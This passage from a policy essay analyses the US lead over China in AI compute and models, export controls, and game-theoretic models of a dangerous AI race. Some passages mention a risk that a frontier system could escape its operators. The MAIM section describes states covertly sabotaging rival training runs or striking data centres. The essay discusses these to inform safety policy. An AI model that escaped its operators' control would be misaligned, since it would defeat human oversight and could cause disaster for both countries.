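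The record therefore supports the view that the two governments can agree on warnings, general promises and exchanges of views while the US denies China chips. It doesn't show whether chip denial would block an agreement that required either country to give something up, because neither government has publicly proposed one to the other. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they will also have to decide what happens to the tariff truce.

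## How large the US lead is

An American negotiator who wanted to trade some of the US lead for Chinese restraint would need to know how large the lead is, which depends on the measure. Possible measures include the AI chips each country's companies make in a year, the compute they already have, the size of their largest data centres, the months between comparable models, and how much each economy uses AI. Nvidia will make about 26 times as much compute this year as Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, but in the spring the best Chinese models were only about eight months behind the best American ones.

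### Chips made in a year

Analysts add up the computing power of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so in H100-equivalents the totals are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and only 6 percent even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals that most favor Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also estimated 4 percent for 2026 and expected 2 percent in 2027.

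High-bandwidth memory is the bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei could make 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory, 430,000 with Samsung memory it had stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and 320,000 with new Chinese or newly smuggled memory. Once the foreign stockpile is gone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The comparison leaves out chips designed by Google, Amazon and several Chinese companies besides Huawei. Nvidia's output also isn't the same as American compute, because Nvidia sells chips all over the world. Peak speed is an imperfect guide to usefulness, since running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. On that measure, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's newest chip and Nvidia's B300 may offer about the same value per dollar. But Huawei's software is much less mature, so its chips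 probably fall further short of their peak speed than Nvidia's do.

### Compute already installed

Installed compute is a better measure of what a country can do today, but estimates of it vary more. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), gives the United States roughly seven times as much as China. Parrack uses a ratio of nine to one. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China about 15 percent of the world's AI compute and countries other than the United States and China 10 percent, which leaves the United States with 75 percent, five times China's share.

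Much of the disagreement is about China's total. ChinaTalk counted the chips supplied to China and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk analysis estimated the total from how much people in China use AI and got a minimum of 558,000. The companion analysis reaches 2.8 million only by assuming that the whole stock of chips is busy 20 percent of the time. If the United States had 20 million H100-equivalents, it would have about 7 times China's total using the 2.8 million figure and about 36 times using the 558,000 figure.

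Smuggling adds uncertainty. Epoch AI collected allegations of diverted chips from 2024 and 2025, then adjusted for false reports and undiscovered cases. The allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. SemiAnalysis's more recent figure of 1.5 gigawatts implies at least 750,000 chips, many of them probably faster than an H100.

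Part of SemiAnalysis's evidence comes from customs records, where Nanos and colleagues report that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan does. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it first went, so servers that travel through Malaysia appear only in the Chinese figures. The customs category includes ordinary servers, but the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which points strongly to AI hardware. This evidence establishes that a large indirect trade exists, but it is much less useful for counting chips.

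Analysts also have to decide whose compute a rented chip counts as. An Nvidia chip in Malaysia may belong to a Singaporean company but run ByteDance's workloads all day. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. By that measure, it estimates that strict enforcement of the controls would widen the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times.

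Anthropic cited a similar figure in May 2026, from a study that projected the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The projection was based on the assumption that Washington would tighten its restrictions first, so using it as today's ratio overstates the lead.

### The largest site

Large buildings are harder to hide than chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They used the type, size and number of cooling units on each roof to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They excluded one zone because it had few cooling towers, and AI servers give off much more heat than ordinary ones. They estimated that the remaining four buildings together had room for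 286 megawatts of computers. In one image the fans on the cooling towers were blurred, which suggests they were turning.

They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips filled the buildings, assuming four months between sale and use. Three of the four buildings appear to be running, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. That is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. If the Colossus figure is exact, the Horinger interval gives a ratio between 8 and 32.

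Horinger may not be China's largest site, because Cottier and Bye think two others could match or slightly exceed it. On its *Huawei Horinger* page, Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would still be far less than Colossus 2 has now.

The size of the largest site matters less for training than it seems. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could do that many 8-bit operations in about a week at full speed, or in three weeks at a third of full speed. A Chinese company with the right methods could therefore train such a model there. It would have much more trouble running the thousands of experiments needed to find those methods while also serving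 millions of customers.

### Months between models

The most careful public comparison of US and Chinese models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the US government. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

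CAISI scored the models with a statistical method from school exams, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Every 200 points on its scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

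| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing software bugs (public test) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (test set not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (test set not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

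Scores on the first three tests are too high and too close together to show much of a gap. The bottom three are harder, and developers can't easily train for the two that are not public. DeepSeek's report relied on tests where its model did well, and implied a gap of only about two months. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so the dispute is mostly about which tests to count. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which is a good reason to prefer its estimate.

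CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. It gives no margin of error for its eight-month estimate, and its limits on how long a model could work on each task might have lowered the scores of models that do better with more time. Still, other estimates are close. Wang puts the gap at six to nine months, and Anthropic at "at least several months". In January 2025, Amodei estimated seven to ten months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted in May 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones by the end of the year. By CAISI's measure they didn't, though someone who looked only at the mathematics scores might think they had.

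The difference in ability between US and Chinese models can grow even if the lag stays at eight months. If AI improves faster than it did two years ago, eight months of American progress now brings more improvement than it did then. Judging military advantage therefore also requires knowing what the newer models can do that the older ones cannot.

### Use across the economy

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services, not to build artificial general intelligence. If he is right, China's models could be eight months behind without slowing its progress toward those goals.

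There are almost no good figures for the US lead in AI use. Surveys count a company that uses a chatbot once a week the same as one that has automated its warehouse. Revenue comparisons favour the United States because American companies charge much more, while many Chinese models are free to download. The location of the computers doesn't show whose AI people are using either. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

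### From a compute ratio to months

A ninefold lead in compute and an eight-month lead in models may sound inconsistent, but a simple formula shows that they fit together quite well. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose the leader has R times as much as the follower, and that it grows by a factor of G every year for both. The follower reaches the leader's present level when its own effective compute has grown R times. That takes L years, where G raised to the power L equals R, so

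L = ln R / ln G

G is roughly 10 if we use two figures given earlier. According to CNAS, the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, so better methods multiply effective compute by about 2.8 a year. The largest data centre doubles every seven months, a factor of about 3.3 a year. Multiplying the two gives 9.3. If the yearly gain from better methods is about three times the CNAS figure, G is closer to 30.

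The table gives the lag in months for several of the ratios above.

| What the ratio compares | R | Lag if G = 10 | Lag if G = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading American laboratory and a Chinese one | 3.5 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Installed compute in each country | 7 | 10.1 | 6.9 |
| Installed compute after tighter controls | 11 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Largest sites | 14 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 | 26 | 17.0 | 11.5 |

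The observed lag of eight months is within the range for a ratio of 7, which is probably close to the actual ratio of installed compute today. This is only a weak test of the formula, because a suitable choice of R and G could match almost any lag between four and seventeen months.

The formula also assumes that both countries use equally good methods, put the same share of their compute into new models, and grow at the same rate. It is still useful for showing how little a larger compute lead adds to the lag. Doubling R lengthens the lag by 3.6 months if G is 10, and by 2.4 months if G is 30. Strict enforcement of the kind Rhodium Group describes would therefore add about three months to the American lead. A lead of 24 months, the top of Anthropic's target range, would need a compute ratio of 100 if G is 10 and 900 if G is 30.

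Anthropic could reply that the ratio will grow, because it expects a lead in compute to speed up research and so make the leader's effective compute grow faster than the follower's. If American effective compute grew tenfold a year and Chinese sevenfold, the lag would get longer every year even with the same chips. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research only 1.9 times as fast suggests this effect is real but smaller than the hardware figures imply.

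### Why the models are closer than the chips

The logarithm in the formula accounts for some of the difference between the two gaps. The rest comes from factors that national compute totals don't include.

Methods are probably the most important factor that the compute ratio leaves out. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the compute used to train Claude. Researchers publish many of these methods, and others spread when people change jobs or rivals work out how a company did something. Chinese laboratories get those improvements without paying for the experiments that led to them. But some methods stay secret, and if American companies can protect more of them, the compute ratio will understate their lead. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for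 AI research.

Distillation narrows the gap further. Suppose, for illustration, that access to American models' outputs has the same effect as tripling a Chinese laboratory's compute. With R at 11 and G at 10, the lag falls from 12.5 months to 6.8. In this example, stopping distillation would add nearly six months to the lead, much more than doubling the compute ratio would. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories still need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, so chip denial could reduce distillation too.

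Smuggled and rented chips affect R itself. If Epoch AI is right that diverted chips added a quarter to China's supply, removing them would raise R by a quarter and lengthen the US lead by only about a month. If smuggling were three times as large, removing those chips would add two to three months. Rented chips probably matter more for the best models. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia.

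Public tests also miss models that companies have not released. Parrack notes that OpenAI cancelled one release this year, and a developer may use a model internally for months before customers see it. If American companies hold models back three months longer than Chinese companies, a public gap of eight months means an actual gap of eleven. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and Anthropic thinks they are increasingly keeping their best work private.

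### How much of the lead the controls caused

American companies had more money and better chips before October 2022, so the controls can't explain the whole lead. To separate the causes, *Why America Wins* estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60 percent more for compute than they would without US restrictions, and that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. By those figures, the United States gained 1.6 × 4 = 6.4 times as much new compute. The higher price accounts for the factor of 1.6, which corresponds to roughly two months of lead under the formula.

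That is probably too low. Companies spend less when they can't buy what they want, so the controls may have caused some of the lower spending as well as the higher prices. DeepSeek's founder has said that his problem was chips, not money, but Chan thinks Chinese laboratories are also short of capital. If the controls caused all of the difference in spending, they would explain nearly the whole gap in new compute. The true share is somewhere between these two estimates, and nobody has a good way to find it.

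Selling chips would have a larger effect, according to forecasts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, modelled how much AI compute each country would gain in 2026. With no American exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much as China. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the ratio would fall below 4. In the most generous case, with similar chips from other American companies also on sale, China would gain slightly more than the United States. CFR calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029.

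These results depend heavily on how many chips China would actually buy, and it has bought very few H200s. The figure of 31 is just as unrealistic in the other direction, because many chips have been smuggled into China. The models are good evidence that unlimited sales would shrink the American lead, but they don't measure what the controls have achieved so far.

The rule on rented compute should provide better evidence. *The Business Times* reported in November 2026 that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented Nvidia chips (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The report relies on unnamed sources, and a company that wants help from Beijing or leniency from Washington has a reason to sound worried.

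If Moonshot is right, its customers would notice the change mainly between releases. Suppose each new model is eight months behind the frontier at release. With a release every six months, the model is 14 months behind just before it is replaced. With one release a year, it is 20 months behind.

Other forecasts are milder. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts a gap of up to nine months. That is hardly worse than the gap CAISI measured in April, so either the expected damage is small or the forecast starts from a smaller gap. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the party newspaper *Global Times*, relays a CNBC report that limits on Nvidia chips and distillation could widen the gap through 2027. The newspaper acknowledged in its own headline that frontier training in China "faces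 challenges".

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues, much as Jensen Huang does, that depriving China of American chips will strengthen its own chipmakers. Feith (2026), a supporter of the export controls who testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June, replies that Chinese chips are falling further behind, largely because of the controls. He estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

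Huawei could lose ground to Nvidia even while improving quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make nearly twice as many chips this year as last, but it also expects each chip to fall further behind Nvidia's. Huawei's factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so Epoch AI expects them to stay a generation or more behind until at least the end of the decade. China's prospects are better in memory. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

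None of this says whether Chinese memory makers would have grown more slowly without the controls. Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much depends on the answer. They give these ratios of American to Chinese compute in 2030:

| | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Washington sells access to US compute through American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Washington enforces strict controls | 17 | 5 |

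Within either column, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. If Brookings is right that strict controls make Chinese output grow quickly, the comparison is between the top left and the bottom right, and both ratios are 5. Strict controls would then have produced a larger lead for a few years, but not by 2030. That would require a very strong effect. China was already spending heavily on chips before 2022, so a smaller effect is more likely, with strict controls still leaving the United States somewhat further ahead.

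### What data would settle it

Estimates of China's installed compute differ by a factor of five, the largest gap in the evidence. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would help count smuggled chips, at least those exported after it became law. The rule on rented compute already requires large data-centre operators to identify their customers. If BIS published the total compute rented to Chinese companies, without naming anyone, analysts could stop guessing about a large part of China's supply. Chinese-made chips would still be hard to count, but memory production limits how many can be made, and satellite images can show whether new data centres are running.

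To measure the lead in models, testers need to run tasks that no developer has seen on both countries' models as soon as each is ready. CAISI's method would work well if it covered unreleased models and reported a margin of error for the lag. Developers would also have to say when they finished training a model, which can be months before they release it. Kaplan's correction of outside estimates suggests that they should publish training compute as well. Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose how they divide their compute between research and customers, which would make it possible to calculate R for the laboratories that matter instead of for whole countries.

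The effect of the controls should be easier to see during 2027. Operators that already serve large Chinese customers have until about mid-February to get a licence, so any shortage should begin to affect new models after that. Analysts could compare companies that relied on rented Nvidia chips with those that already trained on chips inside China. The rule is the likely cause if the first group falls behind the second, but if both fall back, the crackdown on distillation is a better explanation, because it affects companies whatever chips they use.

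## How a larger lead changes the race

If strict enforcement adds three months to the American lead, American laboratories could use the time to test their models more carefully, or they could continue at full speed and end up further ahead. Amodei's argument for export controls depends on at least some caution, since he said a two-year lead was appealing because six months of it could go to safety. Game theorists have modeled when the leader in a technology race would choose caution, but their models differ on whether a larger lead makes the country behind more reckless. Many of the models also treat each country as a single competitor, although an American laboratory's closest rival is usually another American laboratory.

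### Room for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

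Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can take precautions only up to the point where the follower would find it worthwhile to undercut it. Call the gap in capability ∆. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − ∆, and winning that way is worth s − ∆ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to undercut as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, and that is true up to

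s = ∆ / e

with a maximum of 1. The leader's safety therefore rises with its lead and falls with enmity.

A gap of 1 in this model equals all the progress a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If that would save a laboratory 16 months, an eight-month lead is a gap of 0.5. With an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level is then 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83, so the chance of disaster is 17 percent. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.33, which is worth as much to it as letting the leader win (0.83 × 0.4 = 0.33). The table repeats the calculation for other leads.

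| Lead over the follower | Gap (∆) | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.6 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.25 | 58% | 72% |
| 8 months | 0.5 | 17% | 44% |
| 11 months | 0.69 | 0% | 24% |
| 16 months | 1 | 0% | 0% |

By these numbers, the three extra months greatly reduce the chance of disaster, as long as they don't change the enmity between the two countries. But Beijing regards chip denial as a hostile act. If denial lengthened the lead from 8 to 11 months and also raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of disaster would rise from 17 to 24 percent. The zeros in the table come from the assumption that a careful enough team can remove all the risk, which nobody knows how to do with very powerful AI.

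In the model, adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous. With maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Knowledge of capabilities also adds to the danger. If the two teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster would be 50 percent, because neither would know that it had a close rival.

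### Followers who gamble

In that model the most capable team always wins, so the follower's carelessness never hurts anyone. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops this assumption. Two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In each period a state can wait, deploy a modest version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that is behind can therefore still win or cause such a disaster.

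In the model, winning scores 0, losing scores −e, where e is the level of enmity, and a disaster scores −1. Take a simplified case in which a follower is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys what it has now, it has a 19 percent chance of winning, an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 70 percent chance of losing anyway. At an enmity of 0.6, waiting scores −0.6 and gambling scores −0.53, so it gambles. At an enmity of 0.3, waiting scores −0.3 and gambling scores −0.32, so it holds back. If its technology were so poor that it had only a 1 percent chance of winning, it would hold back even at 0.6.

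The effect of a gap depends on the follower. If enmity is high and the follower's weaker technology still works fairly well, a close race is safer than an unequal one, because a follower that catches up can get the same performance from technology it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the follower is far behind, the follower waits, and the unequal race is safer. Stafford and colleagues find that a leader facing a reckless follower may itself deploy early, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

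The two models disagree mainly about whether a less advanced competitor can win or cause a disaster. The later model is more realistic about loss of control, since a Chinese laboratory eight months behind could still release a system that escaped its operators. It also gives competitors a reason to be patient, because waiting makes the technology safer, while in the earlier model each team chooses its safety level only once. But if the first country to reach some capability could stop all others from reaching it, the follower's mistakes would matter much less, and the earlier model would be the better guide.

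China's models perform about as well as American ones did eight months earlier, so China looks like a capable follower. If its leaders also think an American victory would be very bad for them, the second model puts today's race in the range where followers gamble. A much larger lead might take China out of that range, but nobody knows how much larger, and China would still be in it during the months the lead took to grow. The authors warn against treating their results as advice to widen or narrow a gap, and think lowering enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never reduces the danger.

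Later models change other assumptions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that a race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance gives a much better chance of winning. They also partly disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of rivals knowing each other's capabilities. Rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. They find that sharing this information is safer overall than each side knowing only its own capability, unless the race is highly decisive.

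*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives more reason to hope that self-interest could keep countries from racing. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose between racing and a moratorium, and racing multiplies a country's odds of winning by an amount that depends on how uncertain the technology is. If that amount is 2.7, racing while the other country pauses raises a tied country's chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent. It raises a frontrunner's chance only from 95 to 98 percent, so a small risk of disaster would be enough to make racing a mistake for the frontrunner. It raises the laggard's chance from 5 to about 12 percent. A large lead reduces what both countries gain by racing, but the laggard still gains more than twice as much as the frontrunner.

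*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the risk of a shared disaster may not give countries a good reason to wait. Ordinary investment theory advises delay when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. But if the disaster would harm a country equally whoever caused it, the harm cancels out when that country compares going first with letting its rival go first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival.

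There is a little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played two-player races. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned the player more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

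Players facing a 90 percent maximum were no more careful than those facing 60 percent, although the experimenters had predicted they would be. Looking for other patterns afterwards, the experimenters found that a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were more than 80 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen it. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This supports the idea that a lead makes people careful, but only weakly, because the result barely passed the usual statistical test in one version of the analysis and failed it in another. A lead didn't have this effect on players who had just made an unsafe choice. On average, race winners chose the unsafe option more often than losers did.

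A laboratory that got ahead by cutting corners may therefore keep doing so. The experiment is a poor guide to how governments behave, though. Its setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, while a runaway AI system would harm both sides.

### Sabotage

A country that is behind in AI can try to slow the leader down as well as catch up. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI would sabotage the rival's project rather than let it succeed. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The attacker might start with spies and covert cyber attacks on training runs, then launch missile strikes on data centres if those failed. Because both the United States and China could do this, neither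 could expect to complete a bid for dominance. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the two countries are already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which either would risk sabotage by the other if it made a bid for AI dominance. To make this more stable, it suggests that governments could agree on which responses count as escalation, build data centres away from cities, and share enough information to show that a project isn't a bid for dominance. It also favours tracking AI chips, mainly to keep them away from terrorists and rogue states.

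If they are right, a very large lead is dangerous to the country that holds it, because it brings the rival closer to the point where attacking seems better than waiting. Suppose a cyber attack sets the leader back three months. That would erase a three-month lead, but a leader who started twelve months ahead would still be nine months ahead, so the follower would have to attack repeatedly or do something far more destructive. A longer lead therefore makes minor sabotage less useful and a major attack more tempting. Stafford and colleagues note a parallel between a follower's incentive to deploy early and the incentive to launch a preventive war.

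In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could learn enough about the other's projects to know when to act. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't detect a better training method. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would cause a long enough delay, and they point out that there is no agreed red line. These are serious problems, because a threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it.

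The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails on timing. A government with secure missiles can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real. Under MAIM, it has to act before its rival succeeds, or it may lose the ability to act. This gives the attacker a reason to hurry and the builder a reason to hide its work, and Schelling's kind of stability was meant to remove both incentives. A defender of MAIM could reply that the danger exists whether or not anyone names it, and that a covert cyberattack is a much smaller step than a war. That is a reasonable description of the situation, but it doesn't make widening the lead any safer.

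### What American laboratories did with their lead

Since September 2026 Anthropic has made several choices that slow its work on new models. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He denied that any incident had prompted it. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public for now (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models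 to improve safety*).

The fourth step is an experiment in which Anthropic won't use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so small that he can hardly describe it. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks 85 is closer. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

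The AI Futures Project's forecasts are consistent with his complaint about the amount. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay gains two or three days, about 1 percent of an eight-month lead, though he and his colleagues think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. Lifland also values the wait as practice for longer ones.

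Both measures are real sacrifices, but they take up a modest share of the time available. Part of the delay also protects the lead, since better security makes it harder for China to steal a model. Some readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic was simply between training runs and had presented a normal gap as a delay. Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, thought Anthropic could slow down partly because it and OpenAI had made distillation harder, causing Chinese companies to fall behind. If he is right, this is the mechanism that Amodei described in 2025. But one reader's guess is weak evidence, and Amodei mentions only safety standards in his own explanation.

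Anthropic's earlier record is mixed. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months. That protected the public from misuse, but a developer can still use a model for research while keeping it from customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* notes that the company weakened its safety pledge in the same period.

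### The rival next door

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so Anthropic's closest competitors are American. Armstrong and colleagues assume every team has the same enmity, but their reasoning also holds if enmity differs between rivals. The leader's safety is then the lowest value of ∆/e across all its rivals.

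If the second American laboratory is three months behind (a gap of 0.19 on the scale used above) and enmity between the two companies is 0.6, the leader's safety level is only 0.31, however far behind China is. Enmity between the companies would have to be as low as 0.22 for the American rival to matter no more than a Chinese one eight months behind. Rival chief executives may well dislike each other less than rival governments do, but they compete for the same customers and staff, and Anthropic now also has public shareholders. Denying chips to China does not widen the gap between American companies.

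More competitors may make this worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. This is a good argument for outside evaluators, who could tell each company whether the others were slowing down.

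Anthropic has long given this as its reason for not stopping alone. A commentary on Amodei's September essay quotes the company's warning that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing wider deliberation. The heads of rival companies have expressed some support for slowing together. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the September essay, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously.

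Amodei also hopes that a careful leader will improve other companies' practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in it. In *Part 2*, he acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz is harsher, concluding that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that it could set the same example from second place. A careful leader could plausibly both improve safety practices and speed up the race, but nobody has measured either effect.

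The US government could make better use of a lead over China by regulating all American AI companies at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that if chip controls and strong security kept the United States ahead, Washington could regulate frontier AI at home without fearing that the work would move abroad, at least for a while. American politicians have often treated the race as a reason not to regulate. According to Abiri, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules in 2025, and its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The ban never became law. The White House has since softened this position a little, and its Accord on Super Intelligence advocates embedded evaluators across the industry.

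### What to watch in 2027

The new rule on rented compute should widen the gap between American and Chinese models during 2027, while the gaps between American companies may hardly change. Analysts could then test the claim that a lead produces caution. The most useful measure would be how long each company waits after training a model before using it in AI research, which outside evaluators working at the companies could record. If American companies waited longer as China fell behind, Amodei's argument would look much stronger. If they cut the wait whenever an American competitor released a better model, the size of the lead over China would matter much less than supporters of a lead think. A new federal law or a frightening incident could also lengthen the waits, so analysts would have to compare the dates of such events with the dates when the waits changed.

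Choosing between the two main models of a race would require evidence about how the follower behaves. If Chinese laboratories released models sooner after training and with less testing as they fell behind, that would support Stafford and colleagues' model. A chip shortage alone would tend to slow both testing and release. Sabotage would be much harder to detect, because a successful covert attack on a training run would look like an ordinary technical failure.

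Anthropic says it postponed its next model because it wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had in November. If an American competitor moves ahead in January before Anthropic meets that standard, Anthropic's decision whether to start pretraining anyway would show how much of its caution depends on being in the lead. That evidence may arrive within weeks.

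## How chip denial affects safety at Chinese labs

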